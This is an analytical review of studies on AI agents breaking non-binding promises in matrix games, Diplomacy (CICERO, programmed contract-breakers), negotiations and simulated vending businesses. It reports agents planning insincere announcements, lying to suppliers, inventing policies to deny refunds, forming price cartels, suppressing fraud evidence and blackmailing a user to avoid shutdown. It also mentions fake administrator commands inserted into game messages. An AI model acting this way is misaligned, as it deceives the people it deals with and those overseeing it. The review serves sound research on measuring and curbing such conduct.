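Broken promises hurt the agents in the first round of the volunteering game. Nearly all the Llama agents announced that they would volunteer, but none did, and each lost 5 in every run. Claude's agents had the same result, although only 60% of them had promised to volunteer. The one-shot study's classification counts each of these broken promises as harmless because it assumes that the other agents who promised to volunteer will do so. Claude's agents did just as badly in the first round of the fishing game, where they broke 95% of their announcements and earned an average payoff of zero.

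How much an agent gains by breaking a promise seems to explain part of how often it does so. GPT-5.2 and Claude together broke at least 90% of their first-round announcements in the dinner, the public-goods game and the fishing game, where breaking a typical cooperative promise raises an agent's payoff by 3 or more. They broke 35% in the volunteering game, where it raises the payoff by 1, and about 29% in the joint project, where breaking a promise of full effort lowers the payoff by 1. But the two models differed widely in the last two games. In the joint project, for example, GPT-5.2 broke 57% and Claude broke none, so two models are too few to establish a rule. Llama does not fit the explanation at all, because it lost money by ordering the cheap dish after announcing the expensive one.

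### Why one study finds little awareness and the other finds planning

The full counts from the one-shot study only partly support Shi and colleagues' conclusion that models mostly break promises without showing awareness of it. In 54% of the cases where a model departed from its announcement, it either did not mention the announcement in its reasoning or mentioned it without acknowledging the departure. These unacknowledged departures were a majority for only four of the nine models.

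| Model | Departures that the reasoning did not acknowledge |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 89% |
| GPT-5-mini | 85% |
| Qwen3-30B | 70% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 56% |
| GPT-5 | 47% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 47% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% |
| Qwen3-235B | 21% |

The claim holds for every model only if neutral remarks, such as "changing my mind", also count as unaware. Some of the explicit remarks are directly about commitment. In a fishing game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was assigned the announcement that it would take 0 fish, but it took 5. It wrote that "there's no enforcement mechanism for announcements in the rules".

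These explanations are a poor guide to what led to a move. In another run, the same model wrote that it had announced 0 fish to encourage the others to catch more. It had not chosen the announcement, so it invented this motive afterwards. In another case, Qwen3-30B concluded in its written reasoning that catching 0 fish, as promised, was best, but its recorded action was 5, and errors like this also count as lies.

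In the repeated study, by contrast, agents had planned about 79% of their broken promises in advance. Shi and colleagues call a break premeditated if the agent privately plans one action, announces another, and then breaks the announcement. The share varies with the game. About nine tenths of the unplanned breaks came from the bar, fishing and volunteering games, in which the best move depends on how many others make it. For example, an agent may announce that it will go to the bar, hear everyone else announce the same, and then stay at home, without having meant to deceive.

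Both findings can be true because the two studies used different protocols. The one-shot study gave the models no chance to plan an insincere promise and little reason to discuss the announcement. In the repeated study, a planning prompt asked the agent separately which action it intended to take and what it would say in public, wording that suggests the two might differ. The agent was shown its plan again when it wrote its announcement and chose its action, which made the plan easier to carry out. The two studies also had no models in common.

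The prompt may therefore have produced some of the recorded planning. Researchers could measure how much by asking only for the intended action and then requesting an announcement without comment. Shi and colleagues warn that a written plan may not reflect the process that produces the model's behaviour. Still, a model that writes "announce cheap, order expensive" and then does both meets any ordinary behavioural test for an insincere promise.

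Earlier evidence supports this. *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Spontaneous Rational Deception?* (Taylor and Bergen, 2025) studied how models misrepresent things without being asked to. Shi and colleagues cite the paper as showing that models misstate their intended actions when this is useful, but say it does not distinguish between lies by who benefits from them.

### One Llama agent among four others

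Shi and colleagues also mixed different models in one group and report the largest effects in the dinner game. A single Llama agent that announced first among four Claude agents earned an average of 0.02 per round, while each Claude agent earned 2.62. Among four GPT-5.2 agents, it earned 0.82, while each GPT-5.2 agent earned 2.37. When Llama announced last and could see everyone else's message first, it earned even less, averaging −0.10 among Claude agents and 0.23 among GPT-5.2 agents.

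Shi and colleagues attribute the gap to the models following different conventions about announcements. In their account, Llama treats announcements as commitments and orders the cheap dish when the others promise to, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treat them as non-binding and order the expensive dish regardless.

This explanation is plausible for the groups with GPT-5.2, whose agents were deceptive in 79% of cases when Llama announced first. But Llama gave those agents average trust scores below 2 out of 5, which is odd if it believed them.

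The explanation fits the Claude groups badly. When all five diners order the expensive dish, each gets 2. When Llama alone orders the cheap one, it gets −1.8 and the others get 3.2 each. One would expect the averages of 0.02 for Llama and 2.62 for the Claude agents if Llama ordered the cheap dish about 52% of the time and the Claude agents almost never did. The Claude agents were deceptive in only 14% of cases, so they had probably announced the expensive dish in most rounds. If so, Llama lost most of its money to agents that had told it what they would order. Llama also ordered the cheap dish in its own groups after the others had announced the expensive one, so it may just have tended to order the cheap dish whatever the others announced.

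Two other results make it less clear that Llama agents are easily exploited. When two Llama agents dined with three GPT-5.2 agents, the gap reversed, with Llama earning 4.38 and GPT-5.2 earning 1.53. For this to happen, the GPT-5.2 agents would have had to order the cheap dish often, which they almost never did in their own groups. Shi and colleagues do not explain the change. In the bar game, a single Claude agent that announced first among four Llama agents earned 7.40 per round, while they earned almost nothing. The study describes the gaps in this game as minimal, but its own results contradict this. The Llama agents probably stayed at home, as they did in their own groups, and left the bar to Claude. If so, Claude's gain did not reduce their earnings.

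Groups that combined Claude and GPT-5.2 showed practically no payoff gap between the models at the dinner. Agents of both models ordered the expensive dish and earned 2. A payoff gap can thus come from deception, different habits of play, or both, and only comparing the agents' announcements with their actions shows which.

### Agreements that agents lose track of

An agent can also break an agreement because it no longer connects what it said with what it is about to do. Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, studied this in a negotiation over shared supplies. Two agents each had a budget and private projects that needed certain mixes of resources, such as 3 units of wood and 2 of stone for a project worth 50 points. They each sent up to five messages, then placed their orders simultaneously. If their combined orders exceeded the supply of any resource, both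 got nothing. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash played 720 four-round games, against themselves and each other.

In an initial test, each model could find the best joint plan when working alone with full information. Pairs still ordered too much in 15.7% of rounds. The rate was 24.7% where the agents' goals conflicted most and 6.9% where they were fully compatible. According to a judge model's labels, agents abandoned an agreement in 17.1% of all rounds and in 41.7% of rounds with excessive orders. These labels agreed only moderately with human ones, so the last two figures are approximate.

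Deliberate cheating is a poor explanation for many of these cases, because an agent that abandons an agreement in a way that exhausts the supply is left with nothing. Yao and colleagues describe two patterns. In one, the agent that proposed a split works out a new order from scratch and never mentions its proposal in its private notes. In the other, an agent proposes a plan, its partner accepts, and the agent then switches to an order that would earn it more. They interpret both as failures to treat an earlier agreement as a limit on later action. The second pattern could equally be failed opportunism, and they acknowledge that more work is needed to distinguish such breakdowns from rational defection.

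Private information does not seem to be the main reason agents abandon agreements. In a further test with GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash, the researchers showed each agent the other's projects before the talks began. The agents then misunderstood each other's position in 1.0% of rounds, down from 37.5%, but the rate of abandoned agreements barely changed, from 14.8% to 13.8%.

Communication still helped a lot in this game, although nothing the agents said was binding. When their goals conflicted most, pairs achieved 18.0% of the best joint reward without communication and 63.2% with it. When their goals were fully compatible, they achieved 56.8% without it and 87.2% with it. Unlike the diners, these agents both lost if their plans collided, so each had a reason to describe its plans truthfully. Pairing different models could also help. When goals conflicted most, Claude and GPT-5 mini achieved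 79.8% of the best joint reward together, compared with 63.7% for two copies of Claude and 68.2% for two copies of GPT-5 mini.

Forgetting explains little of the promise-breaking in the two studies, because the prompts repeated each agent's announcement just before it chose its action. An agent in a long negotiation gets no such reminder and may lose track of what it promised. A counterparty that sees only the broken agreement cannot tell whether the agent was confused or acting in bad faith.

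### What the rates leave open about commitment

High rates of promise-breaking show that announcements without consequences are unreliable. To show that the lack of commitment causes the broken promises, an experiment must also include binding promises for comparison. In both studies by Shi and colleagues, models could break any announcement without penalty, so neither study establishes the cause.

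The instructions may also explain the broken promises. In both studies, the models were instructed to maximise their payout, and the prompts did not mention the value of keeping one's word. An agent that orders the expensive dish under that instruction is doing what its principal asked. Many principals will give similar instructions, such as to get the best price, but the results cannot show how the same models would behave if they were also asked to be honest. The published prompts for the repeated game also do not specify how many rounds will follow, so the agents may have given little weight to future dealings.

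Shi and colleagues caution against using their rates as estimates of deception in deployed systems. Their repeated study covers three models, and developers have since released newer ones. The rates differed so much between models and games that they provide little basis for predicting how a new model would score.

A controlled comparison could use the dinner game, because ordering the expensive dish raises an agent's payoff by 3.8 whatever the others order. The same models would play several randomly assigned versions, with instructions that differ only in what happens when an agent doesn't order what it announced.

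| Version | Consequence of a broken announcement | Gain from ordering expensive after announcing cheap |
|---|---|---|
| No announcements | None to break | Not applicable |
| Cheap talk | None | 3.8 |
| Small fine | The agent loses 2 | 1.8 |
| Large fine | The agent loses 5 | −1.2 |
| Binding announcement | The program places the announced order | Not available |

The version without announcements would show what each model orders when it has promised nothing. The small fine would control for wording, since a model may behave better just because the rules mention a penalty. If agents break far fewer promises under the large fine than under the small one, the size of the fine affects their behavior. If they break just as many, they are probably confused or ignoring their announcements, as Llama may have been when it announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one.

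In the binding version, the rate of broken promises would be zero by design, so it would be useless as a measure. The researchers would have to look at what the agents announce, whether their private plans still describe an attempt to mislead, and what they earn. In theory, a binding announcement would end false promises at the dinner without improving anyone's payoff. An agent that must order what it announces does best by announcing the expensive dish, so all five would announce it honestly and get 2 each. To get 3 each, they would also need conditional promises.

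Researchers could run every version of the experiment with two sets of instructions, one that asks only for the highest payout and one that also asks the agent to deal honestly. This would separate the effect of commitment from the effect of the prompt. Another version could have agents negotiate at length without reminding them what they agreed to, which would show how many agreements they break because they forget, something a penalty cannot prevent.

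CoopEval, a 2026 benchmark by Tewolde and colleagues, comes closer to this design because it compares mechanisms for sustaining cooperation. However, Shi and colleagues point out that it measures cooperation without testing whether agents keep their stated promises. They suggest that future experiments study penalties for broken announcements and explicit instructions about what an announcement means.

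## Broken agreements between agents in the game Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players each control a European power before the First World War. They move armies and fleets to capture supply centres, which are marked provinces that let a player keep more units. Whoever gets 18 of the 34 supply centres wins. Before each round of moves, the players negotiate in private, then reveal their orders simultaneously. A unit usually needs support from a second unit to push out a defender, and that second unit can belong to another player. Players therefore need allies, but a player who moves an army away from a border because a neighbour has promised peace may lose the province behind it if the neighbour attacks.

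The rules of Diplomacy don't bind players to their agreements. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) point out in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy* that the versions with and without negotiation differ only in whether players can communicate. Promises in the game are cheap talk, like those in the short matrix games of Shi and colleagues, but players make many of them over dozens of turns and can retaliate when one is broken. Researchers can therefore study whether and when an agent breaks its word. They can also check each promise about a move against the published orders.

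### What agents gain from binding contracts

Kramár and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, started with existing agents that could play but not communicate. These agents had learned by imitating human games and then by trial and error. Each had one neural network that suggested moves and another that estimated every player's chance of winning from a given position. The researchers then let the agents agree on contracts, each limiting what two agents may do in the next turn.

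The experiments tested two ways for agents to reach a contract. In the first, the only contract on offer is peace, which forbids each agent to attack the other's units or enter its supply centres. It takes effect if both agents propose it. An agent simulates the next turn with and without the contract, and proposes peace if the contract raises its estimated chance of winning.

In the second, a contract specifies what every unit of both agents will do. Each agent proposes one contract to each of the others, then chooses one from all those it has sent or received. Two agents have a deal only if they choose the same contract, so a one-sided proposal is likely to fail. The agents therefore look for the contract with the highest product of the two sides' gains, known as the Nash bargaining solution. They measure these gains against what each side could get without the deal, including from deals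 with other players. Suppose one contract would raise the two agents' chances of winning by 5 and 2 percentage points, and another by 3 and 4. Both total 7, but the products are 10 and 12, so the agents prefer the second contract.

At this stage the contracts were binding. Agents that could negotiate detailed contracts won up to 2.49 times as often as agents that could not negotiate, and agents that could negotiate peace contracts won up to 56% more often. Their advantage grew with the number of other agents they could make deals with.

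### What agents gain by breaking them

The researchers then let some agents break their contracts. These deviators negotiate exactly as the honest agents do, and differ only in how they choose their moves afterwards. A simple deviator moves as if it had agreed to nothing. Every turn, a conditional deviator assumes that its partner will keep the contract and simulates the next turn for many possible moves. It breaks the contract if its deviation gain is positive, meaning that the best move overall gives it a higher chance of winning than the best move the contract allows.

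Conditional deviators, which the researchers programmed to look for profitable breaches of contract, won two to three times as often as agents that always kept their contracts. This shows how much an agent can gain by cheating partners that trust it unconditionally. Because the deviators' behavior was programmed, the result does not show that agents start to deceive once contracts stop binding. The deviators also did not agree to contracts in order to break them, so they were not necessarily lying when they agreed.

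### How sanctions change the deviators' choice

Kramár and colleagues tested two kinds of defensive agent. Both keep their own contracts and behave like the original negotiators until a partner breaks a contract with them. A binary negotiator then refuses all deals with that partner for the rest of the game. A sanctioning agent instead tries to make the partner lose. It chooses the move with the highest value of Vᵢ − αVⱼ, where Vᵢ is its own estimated chance of winning, Vⱼ is the partner's, and α is the weight it gives to punishment. The researchers set α to 1.

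Suppose one move would leave the sanctioning agent with a 20% chance of winning and the deviator with 25%, while another would leave them with 17% and 15%. The first move scores −5 (20 − 25) and the second scores 2 (17 − 15), so the agent chooses the second. It lowers its own chance by 3 percentage points to lower the deviator's by 10.

| How the other agents respond to a broken contract | How conditional deviators do against them |
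|---|---|
| They do nothing | They win two to three times as often |
| They refuse further deals | Their advantage is much smaller or disappears |
| They work to make the deviator lose | They win much less often, if sanctioning agents are the majority |

A conditional deviator provokes these responses early because it breaks a contract for even a slight gain. The researchers therefore built a learned deviator, which keeps its contracts until the immediate gain from a breach is above one threshold and the other players' ability to retaliate is below another. They tried many pairs of thresholds, playing more than 40,000 games with each pair, and kept the pair that won most often against six sanctioning agents.

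The best learned deviator kept 99.8% of its peace contracts and 99.7% of its detailed ones. With peace contracts, it won 1.7% more often than a sanctioning agent, or about 14.5% of games against 14.25% if every game has one winner. With detailed contracts, it won 1.0% more often. It broke contracts late, on average in turn 82 of 101 with peace contracts, and won 53% of the games in which it did so. That figure overstates the benefit of betrayal, because the agent waited for positions in which breaking a contract would help it. Kramár and colleagues note that human players also sometimes keep their promises until a decisive betrayal late in the game.

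The sanctions thus made almost all agreements reliable without making the agent trustworthy. Just before the breach, a partner that judged the agent by its record would have seen dozens of kept contracts. The partner's position was similar to that of the buyer whose supplier delivers two small orders and then steals the payment for a large one.

The threat to punish was credible because the researchers had built it into the sanctioning agents. An agent free to choose might not punish, since punishing lowers its own chance of winning. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of sanctioning agents was only close to an equilibrium. Its members could gain a little by breaking contracts, and would have reason to stop punishing others if doing so hurt their own chances too much. The researchers suggest that repeated games against the same opponents could strengthen the incentive to cooperate.

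### Was CICERO honest?

Also in 2022, Meta presented CICERO, an agent that negotiated in English with human players. It scored more than twice the human average in an online league. CICERO combined a planner, which chose moves, with a language model that wrote messages based on them. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) quotes Meta's developers as saying they trained it to be "largely honest and helpful" and that it would "never intentionally backstab" its allies.

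Park and colleagues read the game transcripts and concluded the opposite. In one game, CICERO, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England that it would defend England if anyone moved there. Once England believed this, CICERO told Germany that they were ready to attack. In another exchange, it agreed with England to keep an area demilitarised, but soon proposed to Germany that they attack England. After a ten-minute technical failure, it explained its absence to a human player by saying it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

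As with the diners, a broken promise was a lie only if CICERO already planned to break it when making it. Researchers could check this by comparing each message with the agent's plan at the time. The transcripts do not contain those plans, so CICERO may have sincerely agreed to the demilitarised zone and later changed its mind. The promise to England is harder to explain this way because, as Park and colleagues stress, CICERO planned the betrayal before making the promise. That promise was about what CICERO would do if someone attacked later, so comparing it with CICERO's planned moves for the current turn might not have shown a conflict.

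Part of the dispute is about definitions. Park and colleagues count a system as deceptive if it systematically produces false beliefs in pursuit of some goal other than truth, whether or not it intends to. Meta's phrase "never intentionally backstab" covers only intentional betrayal.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes recollections from Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop CICERO, that explain how the system could still mislead when its messages were mostly truthful. When CICERO planned to attack an ally, its language model wrote candidate messages that were honest about the plan. A filter then rejected all of them because sending them would have hurt CICERO's position, so the ally received no message. CICERO withheld the truth because its ally's ignorance was useful, which meets a practical test for intentional deception.

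After such a move, CICERO often apologised, claiming it would have changed its orders if it had seen the ally's message in time. Zijlstra thinks it learned this excuse from human players, who often use it after a silence. The excuse was false, but it was about the past, so it did not conflict with any planned move. Players often accepted it and kept cooperating, unless CICERO had used it on them before. Zijlstra does not say how often this happened.

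An agent can also mislead without words. Zijlstra describes a game against Diplodocus, which Meta built for the version of Diplomacy without negotiation. Diplodocus, playing Italy, repeatedly supported his Austrian units when this had no tactical use, and he took the support as an offer of friendship. When he lowered his defences, it attacked. His account does not show whether Diplodocus was already planning the attack when it supported his units.

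### How often CICERO broke its word

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tested CICERO in 24 new games. Two to four people played in each, knowing they might face a computer, and copies of CICERO took the other seats. CICERO won 20 of the games. Software translated the messages into intended moves and compared those moves with the orders that followed. It flagged as broken commitments 0.76% of CICERO's messages to people, 1.2% of people's messages to CICERO, and 1.5% of people's messages to each other.

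These rates are not comparable with the 56.6% that Shi and colleagues found in matrix games, because most Diplomacy messages contain no promise that the software could check. The rates are also rough, since only about half of the messages the software flagged were broken commitments. The software looked for promises of specific moves, so it missed betrayals of a general alliance. The study is therefore compatible with the examples that Park and colleagues found. CICERO could deceive, but it probably broke specific promises less often than the people it played against.

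CICERO's victories do not seem to have depended on deception. It persuaded people to adopt a move it suggested in 10.9% of attempts, while people persuaded each other in 21.1%. In 180 further games between copies of CICERO, the best form of communication gained an agent only about 0.2 supply centres, compared with 2.8 for playing France instead of Russia. The 0.2 estimate was too uncertain to rule out no gain.

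People nevertheless distrusted CICERO, judging 14.4% of its messages to be lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. They also reported lying in about 5% of their messages to CICERO, compared with about 2% of those to each other. The researchers suggest that people lied to CICERO more because they thought it would not hold a grudge.

### General-purpose language models at the board

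CICERO needed special training, but newer language models can play Diplomacy without it. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) tracked the promises of four models over eight games each. Each model played France against copies of a small open-weight model. One copy of GPT-4o identified France's promises, and another judged whether France's next orders kept them. The average rate of broken promises ranged from 35.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51.2% for Kimi K2. The rate depended heavily on what the models had promised.

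| Promise | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3 | Mistral Small | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not to interfere | 10.4% | 25.3% | 23.2% | 29.9% |
| Not to attack | 18.9% | 34.1% | 28.7% | 49.3% |
| To join an attack | 59.8% | 62.3% | 78.1% | 61.6% |
| To support a unit | 65.8% | 74.4% | 76.0% | 71.8% |

Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models have some grasp of what a promise would make them give up strategically, and break the promises that would restrict them most. Incompetence is at least as plausible an explanation for the last two rows. A player can keep a promise not to attack by doing nothing, but joining an attack or supporting a unit takes a specific, valid order, which the models often got wrong. In the main tests, between 6% and 14% of orders were invalid, and the models had particular trouble with support orders. The judges counted a failure to act as a broken promise.

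The first two rows are better evidence of opportunism, because a model has to act to break these promises. Kimi K2 broke them more than two and a half times as often as Gemini. But the sample is small, and the judges agreed only moderately with each other in a check of 50 messages.

Non-binding agreements may also have restrained one of the stronger models. OpenAI's o3 clearly outscored Kimi K2 when the players could not communicate, but the two scored about the same when they could. The researchers suspect that o3's good relations made it reluctant to take territory from allies. They did not test this directly, and Kimi K2 might instead have gained more from talking.

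In a separate test, Duffy and colleagues told a model playing Turkey to win over hostile neighbours by various methods. Lies succeeded in 11% of attempts, and fake administrator commands inserted into the messages succeeded in 31%. All the neighbours ran on Mistral Small, so other models might be harder to fool.

Newer models have played versions of Diplomacy with different rules. In *Symbolic Reasoning Frameworks Trigger Memory-Mediated Ecosystem Dynamics in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), seven Claude Opus 4.6 agents play rival states in ancient China. If no state has conquered enough territory to win after 20 rounds, the one with the most supply centres wins. The known last round weakens promises, as the known last order did between the buyer and the seller.

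### From the board to the market

In commerce, as in Diplomacy, one party must often act before it knows whether the other will keep its word. *Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang et al., 2025) proposes three measures for spotting suspicious offers in the game, and they also work for trades. The table applies them to the prepaid order from earlier, in which the buyer gains 4 from an honest seller and loses 6 to a dishonest one.

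| Measure | Question | Prepaid order |
|---|---|---|
| Bait | How much does the target gain by accepting, if the offer is honest? | 4 |
| Switch | How much worse off is the target if the other side cheats instead? | 4 − (−6) = 10 |
| Edge | How much does a cheat gain if the target accepts? | 6 |

An honest seller's offer produces the same three numbers, so they can identify where deception would be beneficial but not who intends to deceive. The researchers therefore combined them with the wording of each message and trained a classifier on human games in which players had marked their own lies. Of the messages it flagged as lies, 95% were lies, but this figure does not measure how many lies it missed.

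Other features of Diplomacy make betrayal more attractive than it usually is in trade. Only one player can win, so every alliance must end before the game does, and weakening an ally is useful in itself. A supplier and its customer can both profit for years, and neither normally gains from the other's ruin. Diplomacy players also accept betrayal as part of the game. A model that breaks its word there may be playing its assigned role, so the betrayal is weak evidence that it would cheat a customer.

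Welfare Diplomacy, a variant that Mukobi and colleagues proposed in 2023, removes the single winner. *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (2026) uses it to study communication between agents. Each year, players earn points equal to their supply centres minus their units, and each tries to maximise their own total over a fixed number of years. A player with five centres earns no points with five units, but 3 points with two. Two neighbours can therefore both gain by disarming, but the one that disarms first has to trust the other not to attack. This makes the game closer to a trade than standard Diplomacy is, because both sides gain if they keep the agreement but each risks a loss by relying on it.

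In other ways, honesty is easier to enforce in Diplomacy than in a market. The sanctioning agents saw every breach as soon as it happened, knew who was responsible, and faced the same opponent until the game ended. A buyer may not be able to tell a broken promise from a delayed delivery, and a dishonest seller can leave and return under another name. Buyers can refuse to deal with a known cheat, as the binary negotiators did, but few have the means to keep working against one as the sanctioning agents did.

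## What this does to systems with many deployed agents

A buyer cheated in the prepaid order loses 6, with little effect on anyone else, but the harm could be much larger in a market where thousands of operators copy whichever agents earn the most. If deceptive agents earn more than honest ones, operators will tend to replace the honest ones with them. As cheating spreads, buyers may refuse deals that would have benefited both sides, and agents may retaliate against partners they suspect of cheating. Agents that have learned to deceive counterparties might also begin to deceive their users and overseers.

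The evidence for these steps is uneven.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| An agent that breaks its word earns more than one that keeps it | Observed in games where partners do not retaliate |
| Operators who choose agents by profit end up with deceptive ones | Modelled, with mixed evidence from simulated markets |
| Distrust blocks useful deals | Modelled |
| Broken agreements escalate into disputes | Observed in a simulated market |
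| Deceit spreads to dealings with users and overseers | Conjectured |

The best evidence for the first step comes from the Diplomacy experiments, where conditional deviators beat honest agents unless most of the other agents punished the deviators. The payoff gaps that Shi and colleagues found in mixed groups are weaker evidence, because they may be due to differences in how the agents play.

### How choosing by profit could favour deceivers

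In the prepaid order, a seller earns 2 by delivering and 6 by keeping the money. Suppose 10% of sellers' agents cheat, and buyers know this share but cannot tell which agents cheat. After each round, operators copy agents in proportion to what each agent earned.

| Round | Share of sellers that cheat | Buyer's average gain from paying | What buyers do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3 | Pay |
| 2 | 25% | 1.5 | Pay |
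| 3 | 50% | −1 | Refuse |

In the first round, a tenth of the sellers cheat but earn a quarter of the profit, so cheats make up a quarter of the sellers in the second round. By the third, half the sellers cheat and buyers refuse to deal with anyone, so the honest sellers lose their business too.

No operator in this model wants a dishonest agent, but operators look only at profits, which do not show how an agent earned them. If the marketplace caught half of the cheats and fined each of them more than 8, honest agents would earn more on average and would spread instead. Real operators also worry about complaints and lawsuits, which the model leaves out.

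*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the research organisation Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government in August 2026, describes a similar pressure. When agents deal with each other repeatedly, strategies that extract more value tend to win out, whether or not the principals approve of them. Gradient Institute connects this pressure with price collusion, unstable markets and the overuse of shared resources, but not with deceptive bargaining. It warns that if a firm's agents hold back from using a shared resource, other agents will soon take what they left. It cites GovSim, a simulation of fisheries, pastures and pollution, in which language models with neutral instructions usually exhausted the resource quickly, although a sustainable strategy was available.

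### A simulated year of selling snacks

Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* describes an experiment by Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models in realistic business settings. Twenty commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek v3.2, ran a simulated vending machine business for a year. Each agent started with $500 and a few snacks and drinks, and had to find suppliers, negotiate wholesale prices, set its own prices and handle complaints. In some runs an agent worked alone, and in others four agents shared a market and could email each other. The researchers told the agents to maximise profit, and neither encouraged nor prohibited misconduct.

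Some agents refused refunds by claiming that defects were normal variation, or invented company policies to avoid handling returns. Agents also fixed prices with competitors, and three formed a cartel called the Bay Street Triumvirate. It broke up when one member found another undercutting the agreed price and called this a "declaration of war".

Missing commitment explains only some of this behaviour.

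| Behaviour | Is missing commitment the problem? |
|---|---|
| Refusing a refund | Yes, if the shop promised refunds before the customer paid |
| Calling a defect normal | Mostly no; the agent makes a false claim about the product |
| Inventing a company policy | Mostly no; the agent falsely claims that a rule binds it |
| Fixing prices | No; the agreement itself harms customers |
| Undercutting the cartel | Yes; nothing held the members to their price |

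An example shows why such a cartel is fragile. Suppose three machines buy cans for $1 each, and customers buy 90 cans a day from whichever machine is cheapest, at any price up to $3. If all three charge $3, each sells 30 cans and earns $60 a day. If one drops its price to $2.90, it sells all 90 and earns $171 that day, which is $111 more. But if the others cut their prices to cost the next day, it loses the $60 it would have earned on each further day of the cartel. So undercutting pays only if the cartel was about to end anyway or the others are slow to respond.

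Customers benefit from the broken promise because they now pay about $1 a can instead of $3. An enforceable agreement would have kept the cartel together at their expense. Sellers can also keep prices high without promising each other anything. Gradient Institute cites a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, which found that margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three sellers after the sellers adopted pricing algorithms. The algorithms were not language models and had no explicit way to communicate.

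Soltes and Jung also charged the agents $2 a day plus a fee for the text they processed, so reasoning cost money. The agents' reasoning logs show that some agents weighed each refund request at first but later dismissed most requests, often without review. A penalty for broken promises might not help here, because an agent that never reads a request will not weigh the penalty either.

Soltes says the misconduct was deliberate and aimed at profit. The logs support this to some extent, but the instruction to maximise profit could have caused the misconduct whether or not promises were binding. The Harvard Gazette article doesn't mention a comparison with enforceable promises or give rates for individual models. The paper was under peer review when the article appeared.

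### Do deceptive agents earn more?

Andon Labs has tested newer models on the same kind of business in Vending-Bench 2 and a competitive version called the Arena. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the test includes adversarial suppliers, so an agent also has to guard against being cheated.

One result suggests that honesty reduces an agent's earnings. In *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Andon Labs found none of the deceptive or power-seeking behaviour it had seen in earlier Claude models, though Opus 4.8 still joined some price cartels. The model also earned less than its predecessor. But its score fell on a robotics test too, so it may have earned less because it was weaker at such tasks.

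By contrast, Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports Sam Altman's claim that GPT-5.5 won with clean tactics while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds. Altman runs OpenAI, which makes GPT-5.5, so he has an interest in making that claim.

In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 competed in the Arena. They could report each other to the market's management, which never acted. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that one agent broke 11 truces, another 2 and the third 1. The agent that broke the most truces did not finish first. TechFeed gives final balances of about $7,400 for Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi.

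Andon Labs reports in *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) that all three models deceived suppliers in the September tests. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, a risk suppliers take whenever they ship before payment. Claude Opus 5.5 misled suppliers about terms they had already agreed on, which a shared record of the deal would have exposed. It also made up price histories, and Grok 4.7 concealed duplicate shipments. These last two deceptions depend more on private information than on missing commitment. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four Arena games and averaged $10,530, while the other two models averaged about $8,000 each, so deceiving suppliers did not guarantee success.

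None of the three colluded on prices. In June, by contrast, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations, compared with 4 for Opus 4.8. An operator that upgrades its agent to a newer model may therefore get a more or less honest agent without choosing to.

We can't tell from these comparisons whether deceit raises profits, because the models also differ in negotiating skill and planning. A better test would be to give the same model two sets of instructions, one requiring honesty, and run each against the same suppliers. A second version would let suppliers remember who had cheated them. If the honest agents earned less only in the version without memory, the market would select for deceivers only when suppliers couldn't remember who had cheated them.

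### How suspicion turns into lost deals and disputes

Suspicion can end a useful relationship even when nobody cheats. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out that two organisations' agents may attach different meanings to the same word or data field, such as "deadline" or "authorised". If the deadline is Friday, the seller's agent may ship the goods that day while the buyer's agent expects them to arrive that day, so the buyer thinks the seller has broken its promise.

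Suppose 1 in 100 of an honest seller's orders looks like a breach when it isn't. A buyer that leaves after the first apparent breach will place 100 orders with that seller on average. If the buyer forgives the first apparent breach, the average doubles to 200, but a dishonest seller can then cheat once without losing the buyer. A buyer that could check what had happened would not have to choose between the risk of leaving an honest seller and the risk of letting a dishonest one cheat.

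Retaliation can make things worse than leaving would. Gradient Institute cites research by Leibo and colleagues suggesting that agents may start taking more of a shared resource when they see others overusing it. Each protects its own share, and together they use up the resource sooner. The cartel's price war escalated in a similar way, although that escalation helped customers.

### Might deceit spread to users and overseers?

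An agent that learns to win concessions from suppliers with false claims might also deceive its own user, if training rewards a general habit of saying whatever gets results. It might report that a deal is better than it is, or hide a rule violation from whoever monitors it. But an agent might instead learn to treat only counterparties as opponents, much as a lawyer can bargain hard for a client without lying to the client.

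Agents sometimes act against people outside the bargain. In a scenario from *AI Agents Cover Fraud and Crime* (2026), agents told to maximise a company's profit suppressed evidence of fraud and violent crime in most instances. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes models sabotaging code and assisting fraud, and mentions earlier tests in which models would blackmail a user to avoid being shut down. Neither study is about bargaining, so neither shows that deceiving counterparties made the agents more willing to deceive others. In the vending study, the same agents dealt with rivals and customers, but their instruction to maximise profit could explain their misconduct towards both.

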